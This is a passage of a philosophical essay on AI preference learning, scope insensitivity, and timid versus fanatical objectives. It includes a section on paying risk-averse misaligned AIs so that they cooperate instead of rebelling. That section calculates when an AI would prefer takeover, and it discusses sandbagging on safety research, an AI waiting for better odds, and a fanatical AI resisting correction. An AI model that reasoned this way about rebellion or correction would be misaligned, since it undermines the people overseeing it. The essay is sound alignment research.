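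Armstrong's *Full toy model for preference learning* applies the method to an imaginary robot that sorts blue eggs and red cubes. The robot cares more about the cubes but has a meta-preference for treating both alike. The learner moves the two sets of weights towards each other by the weight of the meta-preference, which isn't quite enough to make them equal.

We can apply a similar rule to the donor. Her gifts imply a value of $5 a life in the small rescue and 5.5 cents in the large one, with a midpoint of about $2.53. If her wish to care equally has a weight of $1 a life, it moves each value $1 toward the midpoint, to $4 and about $1.06. The last column shows what an AI would do if it had to choose between saving 10 people for certain and taking a 5% chance of saving 1,000.

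| Weight of the wish, per life | Value of 10 lives | Value of 1,000 lives | The AI's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $50 | $55 | Sure rescue |
| $0.50 | $45 | $555 | Sure rescue |
| $1 | $40 | $1,055 | Gamble |
| $2.47 or more | $25 | $2,528 | Gamble |

The AI switches to the gamble at a weight of about 79 cents, but the donor's wish to care equally doesn't include a dollar value per life. The midpoint is also arbitrary. If we averaged the two values by multiplying them and taking the square root, a strong enough wish would make 1,000 lives worth $524 instead of $2,528.

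Armstrong would measure how strongly the donor holds the wish. However, a commenter on the toy model points out that people have trouble using a consistent scale when values differ by several orders of magnitude, and may not notice the problem. If a learner asked the donor to rate the strength of her preferences, her ratings could therefore vary as little as her gifts do, and the learner would be using scope-insensitive answers to decide how much scope insensitivity to correct.

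Her loyalty to her family raises a further difficulty, because the donor may have no exchange rate between her brother and strangers. Armstrong's robot similarly had no preference between an egg on the conveyor belt and an egg elsewhere. The learner still had to assign numbers, so it gave both categories the same average value, and Armstrong found some of the resulting values odd. If the learner adds up the donor's preferences and values strangers in proportion to their number, enough strangers will outweigh her brother, whatever finite weight it gives him, even though she said "never".

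For preferences about what kind of person to be, Armstrong suggests combining scores with a *smooth minimum*, which gives a result close to the lowest score. Suppose the welfare of the donor's family scores 100 and her help to strangers scores 20, so the combined score is about 20. A sacrifice that cut her family's score to 10 would lower the combined score to about 10, however many strangers it saved. But if her help to strangers had started at 5, the same sacrifice would have raised the combined score from about 5 to about 10. The smooth minimum protects her family only if the two scales start in the right places. Armstrong sets those starting points partly from the person's view of the status quo, but the learner couldn't work out from the donor's view that things are fine as they are whether to start her help to strangers at 20 or 5.

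Armstrong thinks people's preferences generally resemble smooth minimums more than sums. He says most people would find it very bad if everyone had to live in total poverty, even if longer lives made up for it. He therefore keeps some scope insensitivity by default and treats regret about it as a valid meta-preference, which the learner should weigh against the person's other preferences. He recognises arguments against scope insensitivity towards people who already exist, but thinks someone can consistently reject them when the question is whether to create new people.

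He also denies that there is any principled way to trade one preference off against another. The only general requirement is to avoid outcomes that could be made better according to one preference without becoming worse according to another, and a learner could meet it with many weightings of the preferences.

### Whether a consistent agent lies underneath

In *Preference Purification and the Inner Rational Agent* (2016), the economists Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden criticise their colleagues for treating a person as a consistent agent trapped inside a faulty psychology. On this view, removing the person's errors would reveal the agent's preferences. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden see no psychological reason to expect such an agent to exist. A man who picks whichever cake is at the front of the counter might have perfect information, attention and self-control, and still have no fixed ranking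 of the cakes.

The donor has a similar problem. She can do the arithmetic perfectly, and know that 1,000 lives are a hundred times as many as 10, without knowing whether she meant her gift as a price for each life or as a contribution to a good cause. She may never have thought of it as either.

This objection doesn't apply to Fred's mistake about the boxes, because he already wanted the diamond and was wrong only about where it was. In a way, it doesn't defeat Armstrong's method either, since he aims to construct an adequate utility function and doubts that an optimal one exists. But if we accept his reply, we can't justify a learner overriding the donor by saying it found what she really wanted. We have to defend the weights it used, and only some of those came from her preferences.

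Yudkowsky's proposal relies more heavily on people having consistent idealised preferences. If they don't, his AI should detect the inconsistency and stop, which is safer than guessing but leaves open how to value 1,000 lives.

### When a choice is improvable

Economists face a version of this problem whenever they recommend a sugar tax or a default pension plan. *When Are Decisions Improvable* (Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues, 2026) calls a choice *improvable* if a planner with the same information, full knowledge of the person's objectives and a perfect ability to pursue them would choose differently. Calling a choice improvable is a weaker claim than calling it a mistake. A shopper who buys the first decent cereal she sees may be right not to compare forty brands, although a more patient helper could choose better for her.

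People can misunderstand their options, fail to pick the best option by their own standards, or have the wrong standards. Bernheim and colleagues doubt that evidence could ever prove that a person's standards are wrong if she understands her options and picks the best one by those standards. They argue that researchers who claim to have found such a case are often thinking of consequences that the person overlooked.

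A respondent in the bird survey who never took in the figure 200,000 misunderstood what she was paying for, so a learner has grounds to set her answer aside. The donor, however, understands both programmes, so an outsider who wants to correct her would have to claim that she applies the wrong standards when she gives $55. Her wish to care equally is some evidence that she would agree with that claim, but the wish itself might be mistaken.

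Bernheim and colleagues also compared three tests for identifying choices that could be improved, in experiments with more than 4,000 people and 74,000 decisions. They focused on two patterns, caution about small gambles and the *common ratio effect*. People show this effect if they prefer $3,000 for certain to an 80% chance of $4,000, but prefer a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000, even though both chances are a quarter of what they were in the first choice.

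| Test | Warning sign | Result for the two patterns | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding | The person misunderstood the problem | Doesn't attribute them to improvable choices | Misses many clear errors in tasks without risk |
| Confidence | The person is unsure about her choice | Choices without the patterns look improvable | People may be unsure only about how a gamble will turn out |
| Pattern matching | The same pattern appears in a similar task that has a right answer | Choices with the patterns look improvable | The match is much weaker among people who realise that the other task has no risk |

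The confidence test would probably mislead a learner about the donor. She may well be unsure about her gift because she is torn between two ideas of what she should care about. Bernheim and colleagues found that low confidence sometimes has this cause. Being torn in this way doesn't imply that she thinks a different gift would be better.

Economists use these tests only to exclude choices from the evidence, and a choice that passes one may still be a poor guide to what the person wants. When excluding choices, Bernheim and colleagues consider it worse to reject a good one than to keep a bad one. A cautious learner could follow them by asking donors how many lives each programme would save and ignoring the gifts of those who don't know. That would remove some flat answers for a good reason, without assuming that the remaining donors should value lives in proportion to their number.

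Yudkowsky is similarly cautious about people who claim to know what their friends really want. He writes that if a friend has heard the argument and still disagrees, we should accept that answer, because people are bad at such predictions and too fond of running other people's lives. He thinks AI systems need different precautions. But until someone can check an AI's prediction of what the donor would want, it seems reasonable for the AI to accept the donor's answer too, once the donor has heard the argument.

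### Where reflection starts and stops

Yudkowsky accepts that different definitions of volition might lead to different final procedures, each the best by its own standard. He doesn't mind, as long as we end up somewhere good to live. Armstrong likewise hopes that every end point of his method will be acceptable. This is a fair reply if the end points differ only in detail, but it won't reassure the donor if they differ on whether to save her brother.

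Armstrong keeps his hypothetical questions short partly to leave little room for steering people towards an answer. But a person's answers can also depend on when they are asked. Before it starts work, his robot doesn't mind whether it or a second robot does the sorting. Halfway through, it wants to have achieved at least as much as the other robot. If the robot prefers to trust one answer over the other, the learner can use that preference. Otherwise, the designer has to choose. Likewise, the donor might be sure at her desk that her brother counts for no more than a stranger, but find at the hospital that she doesn't believe it.

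A learner that gives weight to the donor's wishes about her desires could go on to infer what she thinks of those wishes. Perhaps she wants to care equally, but wishes she wanted this less because wanting it makes her feel guilty. The series has no obvious end. Frankfurt thought a person could end it by committing herself decisively to one of her desires, but the donor hasn't done that.

Armstrong arranges preferences in levels, and each level can change only those below it. A higher-level preference doesn't automatically override a lower one. For example, a strong love for one person can outweigh a vague wish to be impartial. He admits he has no complete answer for preferences that refer to themselves. Most people probably have no opinions beyond the second or third level, so there may be few levels in practice. But the levels would end there because people have never thought about the next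 question, so the learner would have to use whatever default its designer chose.

Even a finished synthesis might not satisfy the person it describes. Armstrong suspects that people are too contrarian ever to endorse a utility function that an AI presents as the summary of their preferences.

### Other people's meta-preferences

The donor's neighbour might want to care more about people in his own country, and see nothing wrong with giving the same amount however many foreigners it saves. Yudkowsky would have the AI consider how strongly and clearly people hold their wishes as well as how many share them, so a strong, clear preference of 10% of humanity might counter a weak, muddled one of 60%. The neighbour's wish could then count for more than the donor's, because he has never doubted his view, while she has thought about hers and found a conflict.

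*Combining individual preference utility functions* considers weighting each person's utilities by intensity and adding them up. It also mentions the objection that many people have preferences about how others live, such as a wish to spread their religion. Adding these up would give the most influence to those who feel most strongly about other people's lives.

A commenter on *a theory of human values* objects that many people have terrible meta-preferences, and that if there is one true morality, people whose meta-preferences lead to different values can't all be right. Armstrong replies that he would give such people's ordinary preferences more weight than their meta-preferences, and that different people might have different moral truths. This approach requires someone to decide which meta-preferences are terrible. If the designer decides, the learner would correct the donor's flat valuations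 only if he approved of her wish for equality.

### Standards instead of preferences

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think that AI systems should aim at something other than preferences. They think people construct preferences from their reasons and values, and that some of those values may be *incommensurable*, meaning that no common scale measures them. The donor's concern for strangers and her loyalty to her family may be incommensurable. A learner could score plans separately on each value and rank one plan above another only if it is better on one score and no worse on the other. It would then leave the choice between her brother and the two strangers unranked, which may describe her accurately.

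Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would therefore limit reward learning to narrow tasks in which people are willing to put their values on one scale. Otherwise, they want an AI to follow standards that suit its social role and are negotiated by everyone with a stake in them. An AI that distributes a charity's money might have to count every life equally, while the donor's personal assistant could put her family first. Doctors already do something similar when they treat patients impartially at work but rush home when their own child is ill. The donor could support both standards without deciding how many strangers her brother is worth.

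This is probably the best answer to her conflict, but it leaves others unresolved. If her assistant also manages her donations, someone has to decide which role it is in when it gives money away. The people who negotiate the charity's standard will be as scope-insensitive as everyone else, but they might still find it easier to agree on a public rule, such as giving everyone in danger the best chance of survival, than on what any one of them really values. They would also have to decide how far such a rule extends, including whether the charity's AI may give up a sure rescue of thousands for a tiny chance of saving billions.

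## Timid and fanatical objectives

Suppose a charity's AI can either save 5,000 people for certain or take a one-in-a-million chance of saving all eight billion people alive. If it values lives in proportion to their number, it will gamble, because the gamble saves 8,000 people on average, and it will almost certainly save nobody. If its valuation levels off after the first few thousand lives, it will choose the sure rescue, but it may also choose that rescue over a 99% chance of saving everyone. Most people would call both the one-in-a-million gamble and the refusal of a 99% chance mistakes, and it is surprisingly hard to design an objective that avoids both.

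### Two definitions

*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) defines both failures. An objective is *timid* if, however small we require a drop in probability to be, there is some prize and some drop that small in its chance that the AI would not accept in return for any finite prize, however large. An objective is *fanatical* if, for any sure prize and any probability above zero, the AI would give up the sure prize for that probability of some larger finite prize. Beckstead and Thomas call this recklessness, and Wilkinson's fanaticism is nearly the same property.

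An AI can take many gambles and still be timid, as long as there is a point at which no prize would make it accept a little more risk.

An AI that maximises expected utility is timid if its utility function has a ceiling and fanatical if it has none. If utility is unbounded, then for any sure rescue there is a prize worth more than a million times as much, and the AI will prefer a one-in-a-million chance of that prize to the rescue.

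The logarithmic reading of the bird payments is fanatical, although it looks cautious. If the AI values saving n people at log₁₀(1 + n), saving 5,000 people for certain has a value of 3.70. A one-in-a-million chance of a larger rescue has a higher expected value only if the number of people saved has more than about 3.7 million digits. No real rescue will be that large, but anyone can describe one that saves 10 to the power of 10 million people, and the AI would give up the certain rescue for a one-in-a-million chance of it.

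### A chain of gambles

Beckstead and Thomas begin with a dying woman who holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives her ten years with probability 0.999. When she accepts, he offers 100 years at 0.999², then 1,000 years at 0.999³. Every trade multiplies the prize by ten and makes it only 0.1% less likely, so each seems too good to refuse. After 50,000 trades, she has less than one chance in 10²¹ of living past that night.

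The table applies the same trades to a sure rescue of 5,000 people. It compares an AI that values lives in proportion to their number with one whose value for n lives is 1 − e^(−n/1000).

| Trades | People saved | Chance | Value with the ceiling | Average number saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5,000 | 1 | 0.993 | 5,000 |
| 1 | 50,000 | 0.999 | 0.999 | 49,950 |
| 2 | 500,000 | 0.998 | 0.998 | 499,000 |
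| 10 | 5 × 10¹³ | 0.990 | 0.990 | 5 × 10¹³ |
| 50,000 | 5 × 10^50,003 | 2 × 10⁻²² | 2 × 10⁻²² | about 10^49,982 |

The AI with linear value accepts every trade, while the AI with the ceiling accepts the first and refuses the second, however much the devil adds to the second prize.

No choice of utility function avoids the problem. If an AI isn't timid, it will always accept a sufficiently slight drop in probability for a large enough prize. Starting from any sure prize, a finite number of such trades can reduce the chance of winning to any level above zero. If the AI's preferences are transitive, it prefers the final long shot to the sure prize, which makes it fanatical. The proof doesn't assume that the AI maximises expected utility, so switching to another decision theory won't help unless the new theory is timid or gives up transitivity.

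An AI without transitive preferences could like each trade and still prefer the original 5,000 lives to the final gamble. But someone could charge it a small fee for every trade and another for returning to the start, over and over until it had no money left. People in the revision experiments also tended to treat circular preferences as mistakes. Beckstead and Thomas are not inclined to give up transitivity, though they think their argument can fairly make readers somewhat more confident in rejecting it.

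The paradox is compelling mainly for numbers far larger than the world's population. Six trades increase the number of people from 5,000 to five billion and still leave a 99.4% chance of success, so accepting them is not obviously reckless.

### What a timid AI refuses

If an AI values saving n people at 1 − e^(−n/1000), a sure rescue of 5,000 people is worth 0.993. A 99% chance of saving any number of people is worth at most 0.99, so the AI chooses the sure rescue even over a 99% chance of saving everyone alive. Once it can save 1,000 · ln(1/ε) people for certain, it refuses any gamble with a probability ε of saving no one, however many people the gamble could save. That threshold is about 4,605 people for a 1% risk and 13,816 for a one-in-a-million risk.

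The capped reading of the bird payments had a constant of 834 instead of 1,000. Once 3,841 birds were safe, an AI that adopted this reading would refuse a 1% risk of losing them, no matter how many more birds it could save.

Beckstead and Thomas give another example, in which the original rescue is itself unlikely, to answer the objection that 5,000 lives are a lot to put at risk. A raffle ticket has a 10% chance of triggering a machine that saves 1,000 people. Engineers offer to change the machine so that it saves 10,000 people 99% of the time and 999 people when it fails. This looks like an excellent offer. Their next offer raises the 10,000 to 100,000 and lowers the 999 to 998, and so on. After 1,000 improvements, the machine saves 10^1,003 people when it works and nobody when it fails, so the raffle ticket has a 9.9% chance of saving 10^1,003 people instead of a 10% chance of saving 1,000.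 In some cases of this form, a timid AI must deny that the final raffle is better than the original, so it must have rejected at least one of the improvements.

With a constant of 1,000, the AI rejects the third. It would rather save 100,000 people than a million when the machine works, because saving the million would mean saving one person fewer in an outcome with a one-in-a-thousand chance.

The ceiling can be higher. With the earlier constant of a trillion, the AI starts refusing a 1% risk only once 4.6 trillion people are safe. It is still timid by definition, but its timidity affects only choices that nobody faces today.

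### What a fanatical AI accepts

The best-known example of fanaticism is *Pascal's mugging*, which Yudkowsky named after Pascal's argument that even a small chance of eternity in heaven outweighs any earthly reward. In the mugging, the reward is finite. Suppose a stranger emails the charity's AI, asks for the money it has set aside to save 5,000 people, and promises to save N people by means unknown to science. The AI thinks there is one chance in 10²⁰ that the stranger will keep the promise. If it values lives in proportion to their number, it should send the money if N is above 5 × 10²³. If it refuses, the stranger can easily write again with a larger number.

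The probability that a mugger will keep a promise to save N people may well fall at least as fast as N grows. If the AI's estimate falls that fast, the expected number of people saved stays small however much the stranger promises. But an AI that assigns probabilities to claims according to how simply it can state them won't lower its estimate fast enough, because "10 to the power of 10 billion" is hardly longer than "10 million".

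A reply about dishonest strangers also doesn't address long shots that involve no deception. A research team might have good reason to think that its project has one chance in a billion of saving an enormous number of future people. A fanatical AI that judged those odds correctly would still give up any sure rescue for such a project if the number was large enough.

Some of our resistance to this may be scope insensitivity. Beckstead and Thomas suggest that intuitions about enormous prizes may not be trustworthy, partly because we are bad at judging large numbers of people. In hypothetical cases, people may also be unable to stop worrying that they have misjudged the evidence or are being tricked. If so, refusing the research project could be the same kind of error as paying $88 to save 200,000 birds.

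### Lives the AI can't affect

A ceiling on value can make an AI's choices depend on people it can't help or harm. Suppose there is a 1% chance of a storm. If the sea stays calm, a foreign team will save 10,000 people from another disaster, whatever the AI does. The AI can prepare either boats, which will save 1,000 people if the sea stays calm, or a shelter, which will save 10 people if the storm comes.

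The boats are the better choice. But suppose the AI applies 1 − e^(−n/1000) to everyone saved, including those abroad. If the sea is calm, the foreign rescue alone brings the total value close to its maximum of 1, so the boats add only 0.00003 on average. If there is a storm, nobody abroad is saved and each life here still counts almost in full, so the shelter adds 0.0001 on average. The AI therefore builds the shelter, giving up a 99% chance of saving 1,000 people for a 1% chance of saving 10. Without the foreign team, it would value the boats more than 6,000 times as highly as the shelter.

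Beckstead and Thomas make the same point with lives in distant galaxies, and prove that any timid theory has this problem in some form unless it discounts distant lives. They also imagine a utopia whose historians can't quite rule out that the past was horrible. If total value has a ceiling, a small benefit that a few people get only if the past was horrible may count for more than a benefit that everyone gets if it wasn't. So a timid AI will pursue some very unlikely outcomes too.

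The function 1 − e^(−n/1000) handles part of this better than other bounded functions. If the foreign team has certainly saved 10,000 people, or if its success does not depend on the weather here, the rescue abroad shrinks the value of both local plans by the same factor, and the AI still prefers the boats. The problem arises only when the distant lives depend on the same events as the local ones. However, the shrinking would still matter if the AI weighed lives against something it valued separately, such as a forest. It might then let 1,000 people drown to protect the forest because 10,000 strangers abroad were safe.

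An engineer could avoid this by applying the function only to the people the AI saves, so that distant lives don't count. But the function would then either restart with each rescue or depend on how many people the AI had already saved, which leads back to the problem of the experienced lifeguard.

### Gambles better than all their results

Unbounded value has its own difficulties. The *St Petersburg gamble* offers a 1/2 chance of saving 2 people, a 1/4 chance of saving 4, a 1/8 chance of saving 8, and so on without end. Each possibility adds one to the expected number of people saved, so that number is infinite, and an AI with linear value prefers the gamble to saving any finite number of people for certain.

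Yet the gamble always saves a finite number. If the AI took it and learned that it would save 1,024 people, it would trade that result for a new run of the same gamble, and it would do so whatever the number was. So it would regard the second gamble as better than every possible result of the first, even though the two gambles are identical and therefore equally good.

This violates the very plausible principle that one option is better than another if it is better than everything the other could lead to. Beckstead and Thomas show that every fanatical objective must violate either this principle or one that is even harder to deny, namely that an option is at least as good as another if it turns out at least as well whatever happens. The timid theories they examine satisfy both principles.

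A fanatical AI is also likely to become obsessed with infinite prizes. If it prefers a tiny chance of a large enough finite prize to any sure good, it should prefer the same chance of an infinite prize. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a civilisation in the distant future that is almost certain that infinite prizes are impossible. It can build a finite utopia or search for a way to get something infinitely good. If its members were obsessed with infinite prizes, they would probably put nearly everything into the search and continue until they were completely certain it would fail. In the nearer future, the obsession might affect decisions less, because protecting civilisation may be the best plan for both finite and infinite prizes.

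### Wilkinson's defence

Wilkinson accepts fanaticism because he thinks the alternatives are worse. He argues that someone who rejects it must give up either transitivity or a weak principle about trading probability for value, as the chain of gambles suggests. She must also either treat pairs of gambles with the same structure inconsistently or become absurdly sensitive to small differences in probability. Her practical judgments will depend on distant events that her actions can't affect, and she may have to make judgments that she knows she would reject if she learned more.

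The storm shows how distant lives can affect a choice. If the AI knew that the sea would be calm, it would prepare the boats. It builds the shelter only because of how it weighs two states of the world against each other.

These are strong objections to timidity, but they don't remove the problems with St Petersburg gambles or infinite prizes, or show that people want an AI to act on a fanatical objective. A person might agree with every step of Wilkinson's argument and still want the charity's AI to ignore the stranger's email, because she doesn't trust it to estimate a probability of one in 10²⁰. If the AI acted on such estimates, an error in the twentieth decimal place could decide how the charity spent all its money.

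### Ignoring tiny probabilities

Another option is to keep value unbounded and ignore very small probabilities. Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested this in 1714, and Beckstead and Thomas name Bradley Monton as a recent defender. According to the summary of Petra Kosonen's *Tiny probabilities and the value of the far future*, discounting small probabilities protects us from cases like Pascal's mugging.

The simple form of the rule gives different results depending on how finely we divide the possible outcomes. Suppose the AI ignores any outcome less likely than one in 100,000, and a plan has an even chance of saving between one million and two million people. If we count this as one outcome, its probability is 1/2. If we count each exact number saved as a separate outcome, each may fall below the threshold, in which case the AI would ignore the whole rescue.

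Beckstead and Thomas fix the rule by having the AI ignore the best results, up to a total probability of one in 100,000, and the worst results, up to the same total, except to break ties. The AI's choices then no longer depend on how the results are described, but it becomes oddly timid near the threshold. It would not prefer a chance of saving 10⁸⁰ people to a chance of saving one person if the first chance was just below the threshold and the second just above it. It would also still give up any sure rescue for a 1.1 in 100,000 chance of saving a large enough number of people, which is hardly less fanatical than accepting a chance of one in 100,000.

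Ignoring small risks is also dangerous for a system that makes many decisions. If an AI approves a million prescriptions and ignores a one-in-200,000 chance of killing someone with each, it will kill five people on average. Monton could reply that the AI should apply the threshold to all its decisions together, but the designer would then have to say which decisions belong together.

Lara Buchak's theory of risk changes probabilities less drastically. It gives extra weight to an option's worse outcomes, so that a chance p of a prize counts as r(p). As long as r(p) is above zero, a large enough prize still makes up for the low chance of winning it, so an AI that is cautious in this way is also fanatical unless its utility has a ceiling.

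### Training an AI to be timid on purpose

Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), by the philosophers Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill, recommends that companies train AIs to have a bounded utility function over their own resources. They worry that an AI might end up with a goal its developers didn't intend, such as making paperclips, and consider rebelling to pursue it. They propose paying such an AI to cooperate, so that it has something to lose by rebelling.

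If the AI values resources in proportion to their amount and sees a 50% chance of taking over the universe, nothing less than half the universe will persuade it to cooperate. Thornley and MacAskill therefore want its utility to be

u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw)

where w is its wealth in dollars, including the present value of future payments, and α sets how quickly utility approaches the ceiling of 1. In their main example α is 0.01. Such an AI would take a sure $40 over a coin toss for $100, which is worth about $38 to it. But it would still prefer a 75% chance of $600 to a sure $5.

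Suppose the AI thinks a rebellion has a 50% chance of succeeding and leaves it with nothing if it fails. It also distrusts people enough to think there is only a 51% chance that they will pay what they promise. Rebelling is worth at most 0.5, however much there is to win. Cooperating for a promised payment of x dollars is worth 0.51 · (1 − e^(−0.01x)). The second is larger if

x > 100 · ln(0.51/0.01) ≈ 393.2

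so a promise of $394 is enough. Spread over time, with the AI discounting future payments by 10% a year, this comes to about 10 cents a day. If the AI trusted the promise at 60% instead of 51%, $180 would do.

The ceiling is essential because without one, as with a logarithmic utility function, a large enough prize from rebellion would outweigh any payment. The exponential form also keeps the AI's attitude to risk the same as it gets richer, because existing wealth shrinks the value of all its options by the same factor. Developers can therefore reward the right choices in training without knowing what the AI already has or expects to receive.

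The value of α can vary a lot. At 0.000001, the necessary payment rises to about $3.94 million, which may still be affordable for a very capable system. But if α is above about 0.07, the AI would rather steal $10 with a 99% chance of success than cooperate for a 51% chance of $394.

### Whether such an AI would be useful

Forethought compares the AI to a hedge fund trader. Most traders are cautious with their own money, but a fund can design their bonuses so that they take sensible risks with the fund's money. In the same way, a company could pay an AI to handle the company's money without extra caution.

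A rich AI may still work hard for another dollar, even if the dollar adds very little to its utility. Forethought argues that utility differences describe only the AI's choices between gambles and imply nothing about how hard it will work for a dollar. People work less when they are rich because effort is unpleasant, and developers may be able to avoid training an AI to mind effort.

Payment might make a misaligned AI more useful by giving it a reason not to deliberately do bad work on safety research that would make its own rebellion harder. If good work on a task lowered its chance of a successful rebellion from 50% to 49%, an AI with linear utility would want almost 2% of the universe as compensation. An AI with an α of 0.01 would accept $1.99. For research that people can't evaluate yet, the developers could promise to pay later. If the work ended the AI's chance of rebelling, and the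 AI had a 51% chance of being paid in five years, a promise of about $633 would be enough.

### Objections to the proposal

The arrangement works only while the AI thinks payment is more likely than a successful rebellion. A powerful enough AI may be nearly certain it would win, and then no payment is large enough. Forethought accepts this, but expects weaker systems to come first and hopes that people can pay them to help align the stronger ones. But a cautious AI might take the small payments and wait until its chances of winning improved.

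It also seems odd to prefer a 51% chance of $394 to a 50% chance of the universe, and an intelligent AI might reason its way out of such a preference. Forethought thinks this is unlikely. The function satisfies the usual axioms of expected utility, so nobody can exploit the AI with a cycle of trades that leaves it worse off. Facing the same gamble many times won't change the AI's mind either. If it dislikes each of several independent gambles, it also dislikes taking all of them together, which isn't true of some other kinds of caution. Still, Wilkinson's objections to timidity don't depend on such incoherence, and an AI that found them persuasive might want to change its preferences.

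Another worry is that outsiders could buy the AI's loyalty for as little as its developers can. Forethought answers that the AI would care much more about whether an offer was credible than about its size. Developers can build a long record of paying, while an outsider's offer might be a test. This argument is weaker if developers break their promises, which gives them a reason to keep them.

The most serious uncertainty is whether caution learned in small gambles would carry over to an opportunity to take control of the world, which developers can't safely test directly. In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) trained four language models with 9 to 31 billion parameters to behave as though they had this utility function. They showed one copy of each model a description of a risk-averse character, then trained another copy to imitate the first on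 everyday decisions. They tested the trained models on choices between gambles, a format they had left out of the training.

Training made the models considerably more cautious, and it worked better in the two Gemma models than in the two Qwen models. But when there was no list of options and the right choice was to gamble, the largest model was too cautious on every question. All four models also became more inclined to prefer immediate rewards. The models were asked what they would choose, so their answers are only weak evidence of what an AI would do with a real chance of escaping human control.

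### An AI's money and human lives

The case for making an AI timid about its own money doesn't apply to saving lives. Nobody is worse off if an AI passes up a chance to become enormously rich, but billions of people may die if an AI in charge of rescues passes up a 99% chance of saving everyone.

Training an AI to be cautious only about its own resources may be difficult. In the Gemma models, Dhoot and colleagues found that the trained caution spread strongly to choices about computing time. It also spread, more weakly, to choices about saving lives and about a user's money, where it would be unwanted.

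The attitudes might also be linked in principle. Suppose an AI wants only to save lives, and it can always save one more person for $5,000 of its own money. If its utility for money is 1 − e^(−0.01w), its utility for saving n people must be 1 − e^(−50n). Saving one person would then bring its utility so close to the maximum of 1 that it would refuse to put that person at a one-in-a-billion risk to save everyone else. Conversely, if the AI values lives linearly, it will also value money linearly, because each extra $5,000 saves another person, so it can't be timid about money it is free to spend on lives.

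The function is also dangerous because it caps gains but not losses. Forethought describes an AI that likes blue paperclips and dislikes red ones. To avoid a one-in-100-million chance of 2,000 red paperclips, it would give up a near-certainty of any number of blue ones. With lives in place of paperclips and the constant of 1,000, an AI would refuse to save everyone alive if doing so carried a one-in-100-million risk of causing 20,000 deaths instead. It is timid about saving people and fanatical about avoiding harm. Forethought also considers the possibility that such an AI would try to drive humanity extinct to prevent some small risk of an even worse future.

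For these reasons, Forethought advises companies not to combine this function with an AI whose only goal is to maximise welfare. It prefers an AI that follows instructions within limits. The charity could instruct such an AI to give everyone in danger the best chance of survival, and the AI's caution would apply only to its wages. This separates the two attitudes as long as the AI follows the charity's rule because it is an instruction, and doesn't start to treat the rescues as a use for its own money.

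### Which error is worse

A preference learner could make either mistake. If people value lives in proportion to their number but the learner infers the timid function, its AI will choose a sure rescue of 5,000 people over a 99% chance of saving 200,000, and save 193,000 fewer lives on average. If people's concern levels off as the function describes but the learner infers linear value, its AI will give up the sure rescue for a one-in-a-million chance of saving everyone, even though those people value the sure rescue at 0.993 and the gamble at 0.000001.

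Each mistake wastes nearly everything at stake, by the standard of the people the learner is meant to serve. To say which mistake is larger, we would have to put the two standards on one scale, which is difficult. The same difficulty arises when a learner acts on a mixture of hypotheses.

A timid AI would probably do harm more often in everyday use, because chances to rescue thousands of people at a small risk of failure are common, while one-in-a-million chances of saving everyone are rare. But a fanatical AI could misuse all its resources on a single remote possibility, and there is nearly always one available. Other people can also present it with such possibilities by making extravagant promises.

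Either error may be hard to notice from results. A timid AI will have a long list of successful rescues, and nobody can easily count the people it could have saved. A fanatical AI will fail almost every time, but so would an AI that had good reasons to take long shots. Engineers can learn more by asking what the AI would choose in hypothetical cases. Gambles over a few thousand lives would expose a low ceiling. To find fanaticism, engineers would have to ask about numbers and probabilities far outside ordinary experience, and an AI that answers sensibly about ferries may not have been tested on such cases.

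A timid AI usually leaves more time for correction, because it holds on to what it has. But correction can't bring back the people it failed to save, and an opportunity to prevent a catastrophe may not come again. A fanatical AI may already have spent the money by the time anyone objects. It also has a strong reason to resist correction, because even a tiny chance that its present plans will succeed can outweigh everything its operators want it to do instead. An AI with an objective that sets no limit on how bad a loss can be could resist for a similar reason, if it thought a change to that objective slightly raised the risk of disaster.

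Engineers can reduce both dangers by choosing a high ceiling, though they can't infer from the survey answers how high it should be. With a ceiling of a trillion lives, the AI values any real rescue almost in proportion to the number of lives saved, and it values the stranger's promise, which has a 1 in 10²⁰ chance of coming true, at no more than a hundred-millionth of a life. But a one-in-a-billion chance of a large enough prize is still worth up to 1,000 lives, so the AI would leave 900 people to drown for such a chance.

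## Acting while unsure which reading is right

Suppose the charity's AI must choose between saving 5,000 people for certain and taking a 1 in 1,000 chance of saving a billion. It gives 99% credence to the hypothesis that people value saving n lives at 1000(1 − e^(−n/1000)), which never exceeds 1,000, and 1% to the hypothesis that they value it at n. Choices alone can't separate a bias from a preference, so more data on people's choices may never settle which hypothesis is right, and the AI has to act without knowing.

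### Averaging the two functions

The obvious method is to multiply each function's value by its credence and add the results.

| | Sure 5,000 | 1 in 1,000 chance of a billion |
|---|---|---|
| Linear function (1%) | 5,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Capped function (99%) | 993 | 1 |
| Weighted average | 1,033 | 10,001 |

The AI gambles even though it is 99% sure that people consider the gamble almost worthless. It would gamble whenever its credence in the linear function exceeded about 0.1%, and a larger prize would lower that threshold.

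The average of two utility functions is itself a utility function, and it has no ceiling if one of the two has none. Here the average rises by about 1 per life at first, then flattens, and after about 10,000 lives is practically a straight line that rises by 0.01 per life. So an AI that averages utility functions is fanatical, however little credence it gives to the linear one. Armstrong's *Intertheoretic utility comparison* describes the same effect in ethics. Someone who finds it very unlikely that total wellbeing is what matters may still end up following that theory whenever populations are large. If she gives any credence to an absurd theory in which each extra person doubles the value of the world, she will follow that theory instead.

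The calculation assumes that the two functions give the first life nearly the same value, 1 on the linear function and 0.9995 on the capped one. The data don't require this, though it seems natural, because we can multiply either function by a thousand without changing which choices are best under that function alone.

Suppose we instead give both functions the same range, so that saving nobody is worth 0 and saving a billion people is worth 1. The gamble is worth 0.001 on both. The sure rescue is worth 0.000005 on the linear function and 0.993 on the capped one, so the averages are about 0.983 for the sure rescue and 0.001 for the gamble. The AI would now need about 99.9% credence in the linear function before it gambled, so neither scale gives a moderate threshold.

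### Choosing a scale

Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord examine ways to set the scale in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*. Their guiding idea is *equal say*, that theories with equal credence should have roughly equal influence over decisions. If we assume that average and total utilitarianism agree about worlds with one person, the total theory determines almost every decision in a world of billions, whereas if we assume they agree about worlds with 10¹⁰⁰ people, the average theory does. One could object that fairness is owed to people, not theories, and that a theory with more at stake should count for more.

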